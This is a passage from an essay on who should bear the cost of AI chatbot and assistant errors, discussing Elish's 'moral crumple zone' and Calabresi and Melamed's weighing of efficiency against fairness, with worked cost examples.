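The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite danger, that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person working with an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

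A company that appoints an employee to approve its chatbot's answers could leave that employee to take the blame for errors they had no time to catch. If the employee has to approve 3,000 answers in an eight-hour day, each gets less than ten seconds. When an invented refund rule slips through, the record will show that a human approved it, although nobody could have checked it properly. OpenAI's terms similarly make users of its AI agents responsible for overseeing the agents and for what the agents do, even in steps the users had no realistic chance to review.

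The cost comparison can encourage this if it leaves out the nearest person's time. An employee's extra work may not appear in the chatbot's budget, and a customer's two minutes never will, so checking by hand looks free.

### Why the cheapest solution can be unfair

Calabresi and Melamed did not think efficiency alone should settle these questions. They also considered how a rule distributes wealth, along with other reasons of justice that they admitted were hard to define. They pointed out that what counts as efficient depends partly on who is already rich, because people with more money can pay more for what they want.

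The worked example values a customer's time at 25p a minute, and the company's check comes out cheapest, at £18,000. If the customers were poor and an economist valued their time by their earnings, at 5p a minute, checking before they acted would cost only £5,000. The formula would then assign the work to the customers because they were badly paid, even though they would miss a lost £40 more than richer customers would.

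The person who can avoid the loss most cheaply may gain nothing from the assistant. Suppose the Spanish engineer could stop the calls by changing his number, at a cost of £50 in fees and time, while blocking the number in every product would cost the developers £500. Changing his number would be more efficient, but he never asked an assistant for anything, and he didn't expose anyone else to a similar risk. A court could account for both efficiency and fairness by letting him change his number and making the developers pay the £50, plus something for the calls he had already answered.
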